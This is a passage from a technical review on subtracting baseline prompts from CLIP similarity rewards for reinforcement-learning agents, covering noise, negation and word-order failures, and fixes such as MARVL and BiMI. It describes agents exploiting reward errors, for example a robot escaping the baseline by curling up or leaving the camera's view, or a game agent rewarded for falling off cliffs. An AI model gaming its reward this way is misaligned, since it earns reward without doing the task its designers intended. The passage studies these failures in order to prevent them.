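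If λk exceeds 1, the preference reverses, and states lose reward for looking ordinary. This could happen with a short baseline prompt, whose score may depend more on the general look of a scene than a long goal prompt's score does. With k = 1.2 and λ = 1, an odd-looking state that scores 0.04 lower on appeal and 0.005 lower on task match than an ordinary-looking one would still receive 0.003 more reward.

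A designer can roughly estimate k by rendering the same pose with different lighting, colours and backgrounds. The task match stays the same, so most of the change in both scores should come from v. If better lighting raises the goal score by 0.010 and the baseline score by 0.008, k is about 0.8, and λ = 0.6 leaves 52% of v. Removing all of v would require λ = 1.25, but goal-baseline regularization stops at λ = 1. This estimate covers only the appeal of the picture and not the appeal of familiar poses, which is harder to isolate because changing the pose usually changes the task match too.

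### Why halving the preference may not halve its effect

Removing half of v from the score does not necessarily remove half of its effect on behaviour. Suppose two kneeling poses have the same m and q, and one leads by 0.02 in general appeal. With λ = 0.6 and k = 0.9, its lead shrinks to 0.0092. An agent that simply maximizes reward still chooses that pose every time, just as it did before. For any λk below 1, subtraction changes the choice only when appeal competes with task match or with q. (Soft actor-critic also rewards the agent for acting randomly, so a smaller lead could make its choice less consistent.)

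This matters most for loosely specified goals. "A humanoid robot kneeling" doesn't specify which way the robot faces, where its arms are or whether it kneels on one knee or two. Many states therefore match the task equally well, and whatever is left of v and q determines which of them scores highest.

Subtraction leaves q unchanged in this model. The baseline prompt "A humanoid robot" describes no particular way of kneeling, so subtracting it cannot cancel a preference for the most photogenic way. If one kneeling pose leads another by 0.01 in q, that lead stays the same for every value of λ and k.

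That is harmless if any kneeling pose will do, but it is a problem if the correct outcome looks unusual or a wrong state can look like the typical pose. For example, a robot squatting at the right angle to the camera might have the outline of a kneeling figure without a knee on the ground.

Whether a preference belongs to v or q depends on the prompts. In the test by Roy, Bhatia and Eger, the prompt specified only an animal, and CLIP favoured the cat over the cockroach, which looks less like a typical animal. A baseline prompt such as "an animal near a pond" would probably favour the cat too, so subtraction could remove some of that preference. If the goal prompt specified a cat and CLIP preferred one breed, the same baseline would remove much less of the preference.

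### General appeal in CLIP

The model assumes that some images score well with almost any text, and research on image search supports this. *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (2024) reports that when CLIP searches for the image that belongs to a caption, it often returns "hubs", which are images with a high cosine similarity to a wide range of captions, including captions that describe other pictures. On COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, the basic CLIP model had many hubs that each ranked first for more than 100 captions.

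The correction resembles a baseline prompt, but it uses a database of reference captions instead of one neutral text. It uses an image's similarities to these captions to estimate how high CLIP's scores for that image tend to be, then subtracts this estimate from the image's score for the caption in question. This reduced the number of hubs to about the same level as further training CLIP on COCO did.

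This is the closest measured example of removing v. But the images come from a fixed collection, whereas an agent keeps producing new ones and its training favours those with high scores. An agent's designer would also have to avoid reference captions that describe the goal, because they would score highly when the agent succeeds, and subtracting their scores would remove some of the task match.

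Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, offer a possible explanation for general appeal and a way to estimate it with little computation. They examined CLIP's embeddings of COCO images and captions before the embeddings are scaled to length 1. The image embeddings lie in a thin shell around their average vector, and the caption embeddings lie in another shell around theirs. From the sizes that Levi and Gilboa report, the average vector accounts for about half of the mean squared length of the embeddings, for both images and captions.

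Common subjects lie closer to the average than rare ones. Levi and Gilboa attribute this to CLIP's training, which treats every caption except an image's own as a mismatch. A photograph of a dog on a beach may fit dozens of other captions in the data, and training penalizes the model for each match. Placing common subjects near the average makes their similarities less distinct and lowers the penalty.

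An item's conformity is its average cosine similarity to the others in a dataset. It is almost perfectly proportional to the item's cosine similarity to the average vector (correlation 0.9998 on COCO), so one comparison is enough to estimate it.

Conformity compares images with images, but a similar shortcut works for images and texts. The average of s·t over many captions t equals s·t̄, where t̄ is the average of the caption embeddings. A reward could therefore use

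s·g − λ s·t̄

as a baseline correction, at the cost of one extra dot product per frame. Averaging over thousands of captions should make the baseline less dependent on the wording of any one of them.

Rare subjects lie farther from the average, so a striking but unusual scene could have low conformity. Subtracting similarity to the average caption would then reduce the preference for typical scenes but leave vivid ones with a relative advantage. The model's single v does not separate typicality from vividness, so it cannot show this difference. A neutral prompt could have the same weakness.

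Levi and Gilboa also tested whether CLIP would do better without the offset. They shifted the COCO image embeddings by various amounts toward or away from a zero average and recalculated the loss that CLIP's training minimizes. Shifting them toward zero lowered the loss for images that CLIP already matched to the right caption, but raised it for the others. The total loss was lowest near the original position. So the offset seems to help CLIP handle ambiguous images, and removing it could make some scores less accurate.

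### Text directions and collapsing image generators

Replacing a single target text with the difference between two texts has also been important in image generation. *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) used this method to turn a generator of one kind of image, such as dogs, into a generator of another, such as cats, without any cat pictures.

A StyleGAN generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent code, into an image. Gal and colleagues found that rewarding the generator for plain CLIP similarity between its images and "Cat" taught it small pixel changes that raised the similarity without producing convincing cats. The reward also did not favor varied images, since producing the single best-scoring image for every code would maximize the average score.

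Their alternative compares two changes:

1. The program makes two copies of the dog generator and keeps one fixed.
2. It gives both copies the same latent code. The fixed copy makes a dog, and the other copy makes the new image.
3. It subtracts the dog's embedding from the new image's embedding to get the image change, ΔI.
4. It subtracts the embedding of "Dog" from that of "Cat" to get the text change, ΔT.
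5. Training adjusts the second copy to increase the cosine similarity between ΔI and ΔT.

Gal and colleagues plotted the embeddings of the resulting images in two dimensions. The images eventually collapsed into one small region with the single target text, but stayed more spread out with the two changes. This plot is their evidence for less collapse, and they give no number for the difference in spread.

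A two-dimensional example shows why the images stay apart. Images of two dogs start at (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the text change points to the right, along (1, 0). Each image can move at most one unit to the right.

| New images | Closeness to a single target at (1, 0.5) | Distance moved right | Average cosine with the text change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at (1, 0.5) | Exact match | 1 | 0.89 |
| At (1, 0) and (1, 1) | Both 0.5 away | 1 | 1 |

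Scoring against a single target favours the collapsed pair, in which two different dogs become the same cat. The score difference s·g − s·b measures only the distance moved right, so it gives both pairs the same score. Only the cosine between paired changes penalizes the collapse, because the two dogs cannot both reach the same cat by moving straight to the right.

So the protection comes from comparing each new image with its own source image, and the text difference alone would not provide it, but the experiments do not separate the two because the comparison between the losses introduces both at once. Even with the paired comparison, long training made the generator unstable when the change of shape was large, so Gal and colleagues also restricted which layers of the network could change at each step.

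For agents, this is indirect evidence at best. A humanoid that always starts from nearly the same pose has effectively one source image, so the pairing does little to reward varied final poses. LAMP's reward offers no such protection, because its starting image only adds a constant. Variety also doesn't rule out typicality, since a generator can make many different cats that are all typical.

### Doctors and nurses

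*StyleGAN-NADA* gives an example of the preference for typical outcomes that remains after subtraction. Guiding a face generator toward "doctor" produced mostly men, while "nurse" produced mostly women. The paper reports no counts, but the shift occurred even though the method used both the text difference and paired source images.

In the three-part model, this is q. A source text such as "person" can cancel what it shares with "doctor", but not CLIP's association between doctors and men, which is part of the difference between the two texts. Similarly, a robot told to kneel may learn whatever else CLIP associates with kneeling, such as folded hands or a bowed head.

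Gal and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by replacing the target text with the average embedding of about three to five images of the target. If the irrelevant details vary between images, the average should contain less of each one. An agent's designer could do the same with a few pictures of a robot kneeling in different ways.

*HyperDomainNet* (2022), a later method for adapting image generators, reports that when a single target image replaces the text in StyleGAN-NADA's directional loss, the generated images lose much of their original variety and come out too similar to the target. A more specific target is also more restrictive, which in the model means that q has more weight.

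### Typicality in human ratings

People also favour typical outcomes, at least in text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tried to measure how much. They started from psychological findings that people tend to like familiar material and to find easily processed statements more convincing. They then modelled the reward implied by human ratings of a response y to a prompt x as

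r(x, y) = true quality + w·log p(y | x) + noise

Here p is the probability under a language model that has had no training on human preferences, and w is the weight of typicality. A positive w means that raters tend to prefer the more predictable of two equally good responses.

To estimate w, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, then used the difference in average log-probability per token to predict which response people had rated as more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 (standard error 0.07) with Llama 3.1 405B as the language model and 0.65 (0.07) with GLM 4.5.

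With w = 0.57, a response whose average log-probability is 0.5 higher than the other's has about a 57% chance of being preferred. That chance rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in average log-probability went from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. The weights were slightly lower, 0.46 and 0.49, when estimated on all 28,283 pairs with an adjustment for correctness.

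Some of this preference may be justified. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and good writing may also be more predictable. Correctness ratings do not capture these differences, so w probably mixes real quality with a bias toward typical text.

In a second test in *Verbalized Sampling*, five language models without preference training assigned the higher probability to the preferred response in 52% to 62% of pairs from four datasets. This result is harder to interpret because the pairs were not matched for correctness. The preferred response could have been more probable because it was better. One dataset also used GPT-4's judgements instead of people's.

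### How a small bias can decide between equal answers

*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what such a bias does to a chat model. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. If κ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

p(y | x)^(1 + w/κ) · exp(true quality/κ)

When several responses have equal quality, only the first factor differs between them. If w = κ, the exponent is 2, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. A weaker penalty makes the gap larger. The bias breaks ties between these responses, just as v and q break ties between equally correct poses for an agent.

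However, the estimate of w cannot go straight into this formula, because it applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With κ = 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06. The effect is in the same direction but far smaller than one might infer from 0.57.

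Experiments also suggest that a loss of variety is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can produce outputs less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and the dataset. It still accepts the argument that even a reward model that predicts human preferences perfectly can keep the raters' bias toward conventional responses.

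As a remedy, Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes instead of one. Creative writing produced this way was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as writing produced by asking directly. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or slightly worse, so the probabilities may not be essential. Both prompts change how a model produces text but leave the reward unchanged.

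The result for ratings gives no information about the size of v in CLIP, which learned from captions, not ratings. It is more relevant when the reward comes from a preference-trained chat model with vision, because the raters' bias could pass into the model's judgments. *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which learns a reward from a VLM's comparisons of images, mentions the general risk that the VLM's biases could carry over to the reward and then to the policy.

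The preference for typical outcomes could also affect how researchers evaluate agents. If people judge a textbook kneel more generously than an awkward one, their success ratings will reflect some of the same preference that the baseline prompt is supposed to remove. The prompt could then make the agent less biased but lower its ratings.

### Direct evidence from agents

A limited literature search found no study that measured how typical or vivid an agent's outcomes were with and without a baseline prompt, so there is no direct estimate of how much of the preference the correction removes from behaviour.

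The nearest evidence comes from Rocamonde and colleagues, whose regularized reward agreed with human labels of kneeling better than the plain reward did. Those labels record only whether the robot is kneeling, and the successful humanoid agents all learned from the plain reward. Rocamonde and colleagues leave it to future work to test how well such rewards hold up when an agent optimizes them. Zhang and colleagues found that Reward-Zero's signal was better for visually salient changes, but they did not test whether the penalty on the starting scene increased or reduced this dependence on salience.

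The evidence from retrieval and image generation supports parts of the three-part model. CLIP gives some images higher scores across many captions, and subtracting an estimate of this advantage reduces it. The "doctor" example suggests that associations specific to the goal can remain after taking a text difference. This evidence does not give a value of k for a robot simulator, where the background hardly changes and most of the variation comes from the pose.

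Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by training agents on the same task with λ set to 0, 0.6 and 1, using the same seeds and rescaling the rewards to the same spread. One group of people would judge whether the final frames met the goal. Another group, who did not know the goal, would rate how ordinary and how striking each frame looked. Rating how closely each successful frame resembled the usual picture of the goal would also help to separate q from v.

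If the model is right and k is below 1, failures that look appealing should become less common as λ rises, while successful agents should keep choosing the textbook pose. Researchers could reduce the need for human ratings by estimating general appeal from each frame's average similarity to a large set of captions. They would need to compute this similarity with a different model from the one that supplies the reward, because training may have led the agent to frames that the reward model overrates.

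## Errors that subtraction itself introduces

Subtracting a baseline score brings that score's errors into the reward and can give the agent a new way to earn reward without approaching the goal. Other errors, such as CLIP's poor handling of negation, already affect the plain similarity reward but can matter more once subtraction has removed most of what the two scores share.

### Noise from the second score

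CLIP always gives the same frame the same score. Noise here means variation between frames that has nothing to do with the task, for example because a shadow moves. Suppose that both scores have noise with standard deviation σ, and that the correlation between the two is ρ. The variance of s·g − λ s·b is then

σ²(1 + λ² − 2λρ)

The variance of the plain reward is σ², so subtraction adds noise whenever λ exceeds 2ρ. The table gives the standard deviation of the result as a multiple of σ.

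| Correlation | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.18 |

With ρ = 0.8, full subtraction removes more than a third of the noise. With ρ = 0.3, it adds 18%. The noise is lowest when λ equals ρ. (If the baseline score's noise is r times as large as the goal score's, the limit becomes 2ρ/r.)

Useful differences in CLIP scores can be as small as the noise. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) compared 22,000 images with their real captions and with altered ones, and the median similarity fell only from 0.303 to 0.294. This drop understates what CLIP can detect, because in 43% of the pairs the alteration came after CLIP's 77-token limit. In *FewStepRL* (2026), which trains image generators, the scores of images made from the same prompt had a standard deviation of about 0.01, though some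 of that spread presumably reflects real differences in how well the images fit the prompt. Neither figure comes from a robot simulator, but they give a rough idea of scale.

Suppose that, without noise, a frame showing success would score 0.01 higher than another frame on the goal prompt, and that the baseline score varies only with noise. Suppose also that the noise in each score is normally distributed with standard deviation σ = 0.01 and is independent between the two frames. The plain reward then ranks the frames correctly 76% of the time. Full subtraction raises this to 87% if ρ, the correlation between the noise in the goal and baseline scores, is 0.8, and lowers it to 73% if ρ is 0.3.

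An agent also searches for high rewards, so the largest errors matter more than typical ones. Among 1,000 independent frames, the largest upward error averages about 3.2 standard deviations. That is 0.032 for the plain reward, 0.021 after full subtraction with ρ = 0.8, and 0.038 with ρ = 0.3. All three are larger than the 0.01 that success adds to the reward in this example.

Measuring ρ before choosing λ addresses this problem. The test images suggested earlier for estimating k, which show one pose with varied lighting and backgrounds, can also be used to measure ρ. If the correlation is low, a smaller λ or a different baseline prompt is needed.

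### Escaping from the baseline

An agent can increase the score difference by raising s·g or by lowering s·b. Lowering s·b is sometimes easier. If the baseline is "a humanoid robot", the robot could curl up until it hardly looks like a robot, or move mostly out of the camera's view. Both scores fall, but the difference rises if the baseline score falls more than the goal score.

The table adds such a state to the two invented states from the worked example of goal-baseline regularization. The last three columns give s·g − λ s·b.

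| State | s·g | s·b | λ = 0 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid, goal not met | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.130 | 0.01 |
| Goal met | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.138 | 0.03 |
| Barely recognizable | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.110 | 0.05 |

With no subtraction, the vivid state gets the highest reward. With full subtraction, the barely recognizable state does, although it matches the goal prompt far worse than the other two. The goal state gets the highest reward only when λ is between 0.33 and 0.83. For goal-baseline regularization with g·b = 0.85, the corresponding range of α is about 0.32 to 0.74 under the full formula.

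This is one reason to use partial strength. At λ = 0.6, the agent still loses reward when the scene stops looking like the setting. Rocamonde and colleagues gave the more general reason that the direction between the prompts may not capture everything relevant. Escape is an example, because the barely recognizable state is far from the goal, but mostly in directions that full projection ignores.

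Another remedy, besides lowering λ, is to require a minimum goal score, such as 0.25, and give the lowest possible reward to any frame below it. That would exclude the barely recognizable state at every λ without affecting the other two. The threshold would need to be checked against frames of actual successes, because CLIP's scores can be lower for simulated scenes than for photographs.

### Texts that the encoder cannot tell apart

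Subtracting prompts that share most of their words cancels a lot of irrelevant content, but the reward then depends on whether CLIP encodes the remaining difference. The goal "a red cube on a blue cube" and the undesired text "a blue cube on a red cube" contain the same words. An encoder that ignores word order would give them the same embedding, and the score difference would be zero for every image.

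CLIP comes fairly close to this. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO, a benchmark with more than 50,000 test cases. One part asks a model to choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the ...". Another swaps adjectives between two objects. CLIP scored 63% on the first and 62% on the second, where guessing gives 50%. It also had to pick the original caption out of five versions with different word orders, where guessing gives 20%. It scored 46% on COCO captions and 59% on captions from another collection. *SPECS* (2025) repeated the tests and got similar figures.

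Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to CLIP's training. The mismatched captions used in training seldom contain the correct caption's words in a different order, so a model can do well without using word order. When they shuffled the words of captions in standard image-search tests, most models lost little accuracy.

One remedy is to add captions with swapped words and closely similar images to the training data. NegCLIP, a model trained this way, scored 81% on relations, 71% on adjectives, and 86% and 91% on two tests of word order. These gains may overstate how well the model would handle a designer's own prompts, because the swapped training captions resemble the test captions.

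Negation can do more damage than word order, because it can reverse the reward. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that CLIP gives affirmative and negated captions overlapping embeddings. When they had CLIP choose the correct description of an image from four options, it was right 82% of the time on one dataset if the correct description stated what was in the image, but 3% of the time if it stated what was absent. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. CLIP often chose a sentence that said something visible was absent, apparently because the sentence named it.

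Subtraction can enlarge this error. In an example with invented scores, the goal prompt is "a table with no cups" and the baseline is "a table".

| Scene | s·g | s·b | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with cups | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Empty table | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

The word "cups" raises the goal score of the wrong scene. The plain reward is only 0.01 higher for that scene, because both scenes get most of their score for showing a table. Subtraction removes the shared part and increases the difference to 0.03.

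A designer can avoid the word "no" in a prompt by describing the undesired state in a second prompt and subtracting its score. The goal prompt could be "an empty table", and the subtracted prompt "cups on a table". Cups on the table would then raise the subtracted score.

Training on negated captions helps to some extent. Alhamoud and colleagues generated tens of millions of captions that mention absent objects. Training CLIP on the full set raised its accuracy on the four-way questions for COCO images from 39.2% to 54.4%. On their other test, image search with negated queries, ordinary captions could produce some of the gain. The share of queries with the right image among the top five rose from 48.0% to 57.8% after training on one part of the set, and to 54.5% after training on the same images with ordinary captions. Larger CLIP models without this training did no better than small ones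 on the four-way questions.

Later results depend heavily on the test. *Omni-NegCLIP* (2026) reports more than 99% on CC-Neg, a set of negated captions built from templates. *Not Just What's There* (2026) adds a negation module to CLIP without changing CLIP and reaches 96.56% on CC-Neg but only 34.51% on another test. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) checks whether the images a model retrieves satisfy the negation. By that standard, all but one of the specially trained models were only marginally better than the original CLIP. The exception was NegCLIP, whose training covered relations and adjectives as well as negation.

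Progress on relations has also been uneven. On What's Up, a test of spatial relations, *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions* (2025) raised accuracy from 41.0% to 43.9%. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) warns that models trained on swapped captions can do much worse when a test also requires them to rank a paraphrase of the correct caption above the wrong one. Such models may have become sensitive to wording as well as meaning, which would be a problem for a reward because two equally good goal prompts could give different results.

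Replacing CLIP with a generative VLM may not solve the problem, because generative VLMs can also struggle with negation. *NegVQA* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) tested 20 of them on 7,379 two-choice questions and found a large drop in accuracy when the questions contained a negation. As model size increased, accuracy on these questions first fell and then rose, so the largest models may do better.

These benchmarks may exaggerate the problem for rewards that use a score difference. In *CompoSET* (2026), a large CLIP model scored 10.5% on Winoground, where guessing gives 16.7%. This score requires matching each image to its caption and each caption to its image, so a model fails if one caption scores higher for both images. A reward only has to give the right image the larger difference. Suppose the right image scores 0.30 on the goal and 0.31 on the undesired text, and the wrong image scores 0.27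 and 0.30. The undesired text scores higher for both images, so the model fails the test. But the differences are −0.01 and −0.03, so the reward ranks the images correctly.

A designer should therefore test this ranking directly on a few pairs of frames that differ only in the detail that matters. Measuring the distance between the two text embeddings is not enough, because two texts can be far apart in a direction that has little to do with what the images show. The title of *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) indicates that the problem is in matching text with images.

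### Changes that neither prompt mentions

If the camera moves while the robot stands still, and this changes the image embedding by a vector n, the score difference changes by n·(g − b), where g and b are the embeddings of the goal and baseline prompts. This change is zero only when n is orthogonal to g − b, which the choice of prompts does not ensure. For example, a closer view might make a button look larger and raise the score for "robot press button" more than the score for "robot arm".

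Zhou and colleagues, whose method MARVL also projects embeddings, found that the camera's viewpoint strongly affected both the embeddings and the reward. They embedded images of five Meta-World tasks from three viewpoints and plotted the results in two dimensions. The images clustered by viewpoint instead of by task. When they switched cameras every five steps during a successful episode, the plain reward jumped up and down as the view changed.

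With one fixed camera, the viewpoint can't change the ranking much, because it is the same for every frame. The clusters matter more when the camera moves or varies between episodes. They also suggest that differences between tasks are a small part of what the embedding encodes.

Zhou and colleagues reduced the effect of the camera by fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder:

1. The program renders frames from random robot movements from several viewpoints, 500 images in all.
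2. Two copies of the encoder process the images. One produces a code for the scene and the other a code for the viewpoint.
3. A third network, the decoder, reconstructs an image from two codes. The scene code comes from the same scene viewed from elsewhere, and the view code comes from a different scene viewed from the right place.
4. Additional training terms keep the scene code stable when only the camera changes and keep it aligned with the text of the task.
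5. After training, the program discards the view encoder and uses the scene encoder for the reward.

Step 3 is meant to force object information into one code and camera information into the other. The fine-tuning takes about two hours and needs no recordings of successful episodes. Afterwards, images clustered by task, and the reward stayed steady when the camera changed.

MARVL then divides the task into stages and uses two images for each, one of the starting scene and one of the stage's goal. With o for the current image's embedding, o₀ for the start and P for the projection matrix along the direction from start to goal, the program replaces o with

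o₀ + P(o − o₀)

It uses α = 0.8, which leaves movement along the chosen direction unchanged and shrinks everything else to a fifth of its size. Zhou and colleagues prove that this improves the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in squared lengths, by a factor of 1/(1 − α)² = 25. The proof defines noise as anything perpendicular to the chosen direction, so a nuisance that moves the embedding along that direction counts as progress and keeps its full size.

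In tests on eight Meta-World tasks with five seeds each, agents trained with MARVL's reward plus a reward for success learned faster and succeeded more often than agents trained with earlier methods that use VLM rewards. MARVL matched Meta-World's hand-written reward on two tasks and did better on pushing an object and opening a door. It also worked with a different robot in another simulator, where a version without the fine-tuning did much worse.

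Removing the projection slowed learning but left the final success rate about the same, so the projection mainly saved training time. When Zhou and colleagues varied its strength on a drawer-opening task, α = 0 slowed learning and lowered the final success rate, while very high values made results less consistent between runs. Intermediate values worked best, which fits the argument for partial strength. The comparison did not include goal-baseline regularization, so it doesn't show how much the goal images add to a text baseline.

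The goal images are an extra requirement. Zhou and colleagues picked them by hand from the simulator. They also had a language model write the stages and an image model create the images. Agents trained on the generated images learned even faster, but varied more between runs.

### False positives during training

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied false positives, which are rewards for behaviour that does not follow the instruction. They trained CLIP-type models on expert episodes from three games, then negated instructions, played episodes backwards, swapped the order of two tasks, or cut one of them off. After these changes the instructions no longer matched the episodes, but the pairs still got high similarity scores.

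Agents found such errors during training. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the first task is to fetch a key and leave the room, an agent received rewards for falling off cliffs. Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives (missing rewards for correct behaviour). In a test with artificial rewards, they either removed a share of the correct rewards or placed small false rewards over the same share of the map. The false rewards lowered the final score more. But the two changes are hard to compare, because a share of the map presumably includes far more places than the same share of the correct rewards.

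Their correction, BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), also subtracts a baseline, but the baseline comes from the agent's behaviour and not from a second text. The program first sets a similarity threshold that most correct examples pass. Let m be 1 if the current behaviour passes the threshold for an instruction, and 0 if it does not. Let f be the share of time steps at which the previous version of the policy passed. The reward is

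R = max(m − f, 0)

and the agent can collect it only once per instruction. An instruction that the old policy passed 60% of the time is worth 0.4, while one that it passed 2% of the time is worth 0.98. This is a simplified form of the mutual information between behaviour and instruction, which averages log p(instruction | behaviour) − log p(instruction).

For any single instruction, subtracting f reduces the reward for passing but doesn't change which behaviour passes, so it mainly shifts the agent's effort toward instructions it seldom passes. The formula would also work badly for some tasks. For example, a robot that learns to kneel and stay kneeling would pass at nearly every step, so f would approach 1 and the reward for kneeling would shrink towards zero.

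The table shows scores for agents that used Pixl2R, a reward model that judges single frames. DEIR is a bonus for exploring new situations and uses no language. All the agents also received the game's own rare rewards.

| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
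| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, plus DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The uncorrected language reward did worse than no added reward in all three games. BiMI recovered much of the lost performance in Minigrid, and most of that gain came from the threshold, not from subtracting f. Combining BiMI with DEIR clearly helped in Montezuma. In Minigrid, the combination scored only about 2 points more than DEIR alone, and in Crafter it did much worse than using no language reward. Huang and colleagues attribute the mixed results in Crafter to the nature of its tasks.

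Zhou and colleagues wrote that BiMI had not effectively solved the problem, and they used a different filter in MARVL. They were concerned about small positive scores for irrelevant actions, which an agent can collect step after step, much as the stationary cars did in the driving tests. The program records the scores of the first 10,000 steps and sets a threshold θ that 97% of them fall below. It then turns each score r into

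1 / (1 + exp(−100(r − θ)))

A score 0.03 below the threshold becomes 0.05, and one 0.03 above it becomes 0.95. Removing the filter made training slower and less stable, and the agent's performance collapsed on the button-pressing task.

Setting BiMI's threshold requires examples of success, whereas setting MARVL's requires only early, mostly aimless behaviour. Either kind of filter could be applied to a score difference. But both give their highest reward to a false match that scores well above the threshold, so they can't correct an error as large as the reversed score for "no cups". Like softmax rewards, they saturate, but this only stops the agent from gaining more by making such an error larger.

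### The wording of the baseline

Researchers have rarely measured how a baseline's wording affects an agent. In Lundgren's robot-arm experiments, task-specific baselines did worse than a generic one, but each task had only four runs.

When Wang and colleagues used CLIP without further training to rate photographs, the pair "Good photo." and "Bad photo." gave the best match with human ratings. In *Image and Video Quality Assessment using Prompt-Guided Latent Diffusion Models* (2024), replacing that pair with "High Quality." and "Low Quality." made very little difference. That method uses a diffusion model and trains on human ratings, which can adjust the prompts from their initial wording. A reward that uses CLIP without further training can't make up for a poorly chosen pair in this way.

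Changing the baseline from b to b′ changes the reward by −λ s·(b′ − b). If this amount is the same for every frame, the ranking of frames stays the same. A designer can therefore compare wordings without training an agent, by scoring the same few hundred frames with each baseline and checking whether the order changes, especially near the top. The set should include frames that show failures, odd poses and a partly hidden robot, because the agent may encounter all of these.

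Averaging several baselines, which makes the reward less dependent on any one wording, also reduces noise. Suppose that the goal score and n baseline scores all have noise of the same size, and that any two of them have a correlation of ρ. With λ = 1, subtracting the average baseline score gives a variance of

σ²(1 − ρ)(1 + 1/n)

With ρ = 0.3, one baseline gives 1.4σ², which is the noisy case from the first table. Four baselines give 0.875σ², less than the plain reward gives. The benefit is smaller if the baseline texts are close paraphrases, because their errors will be similar.
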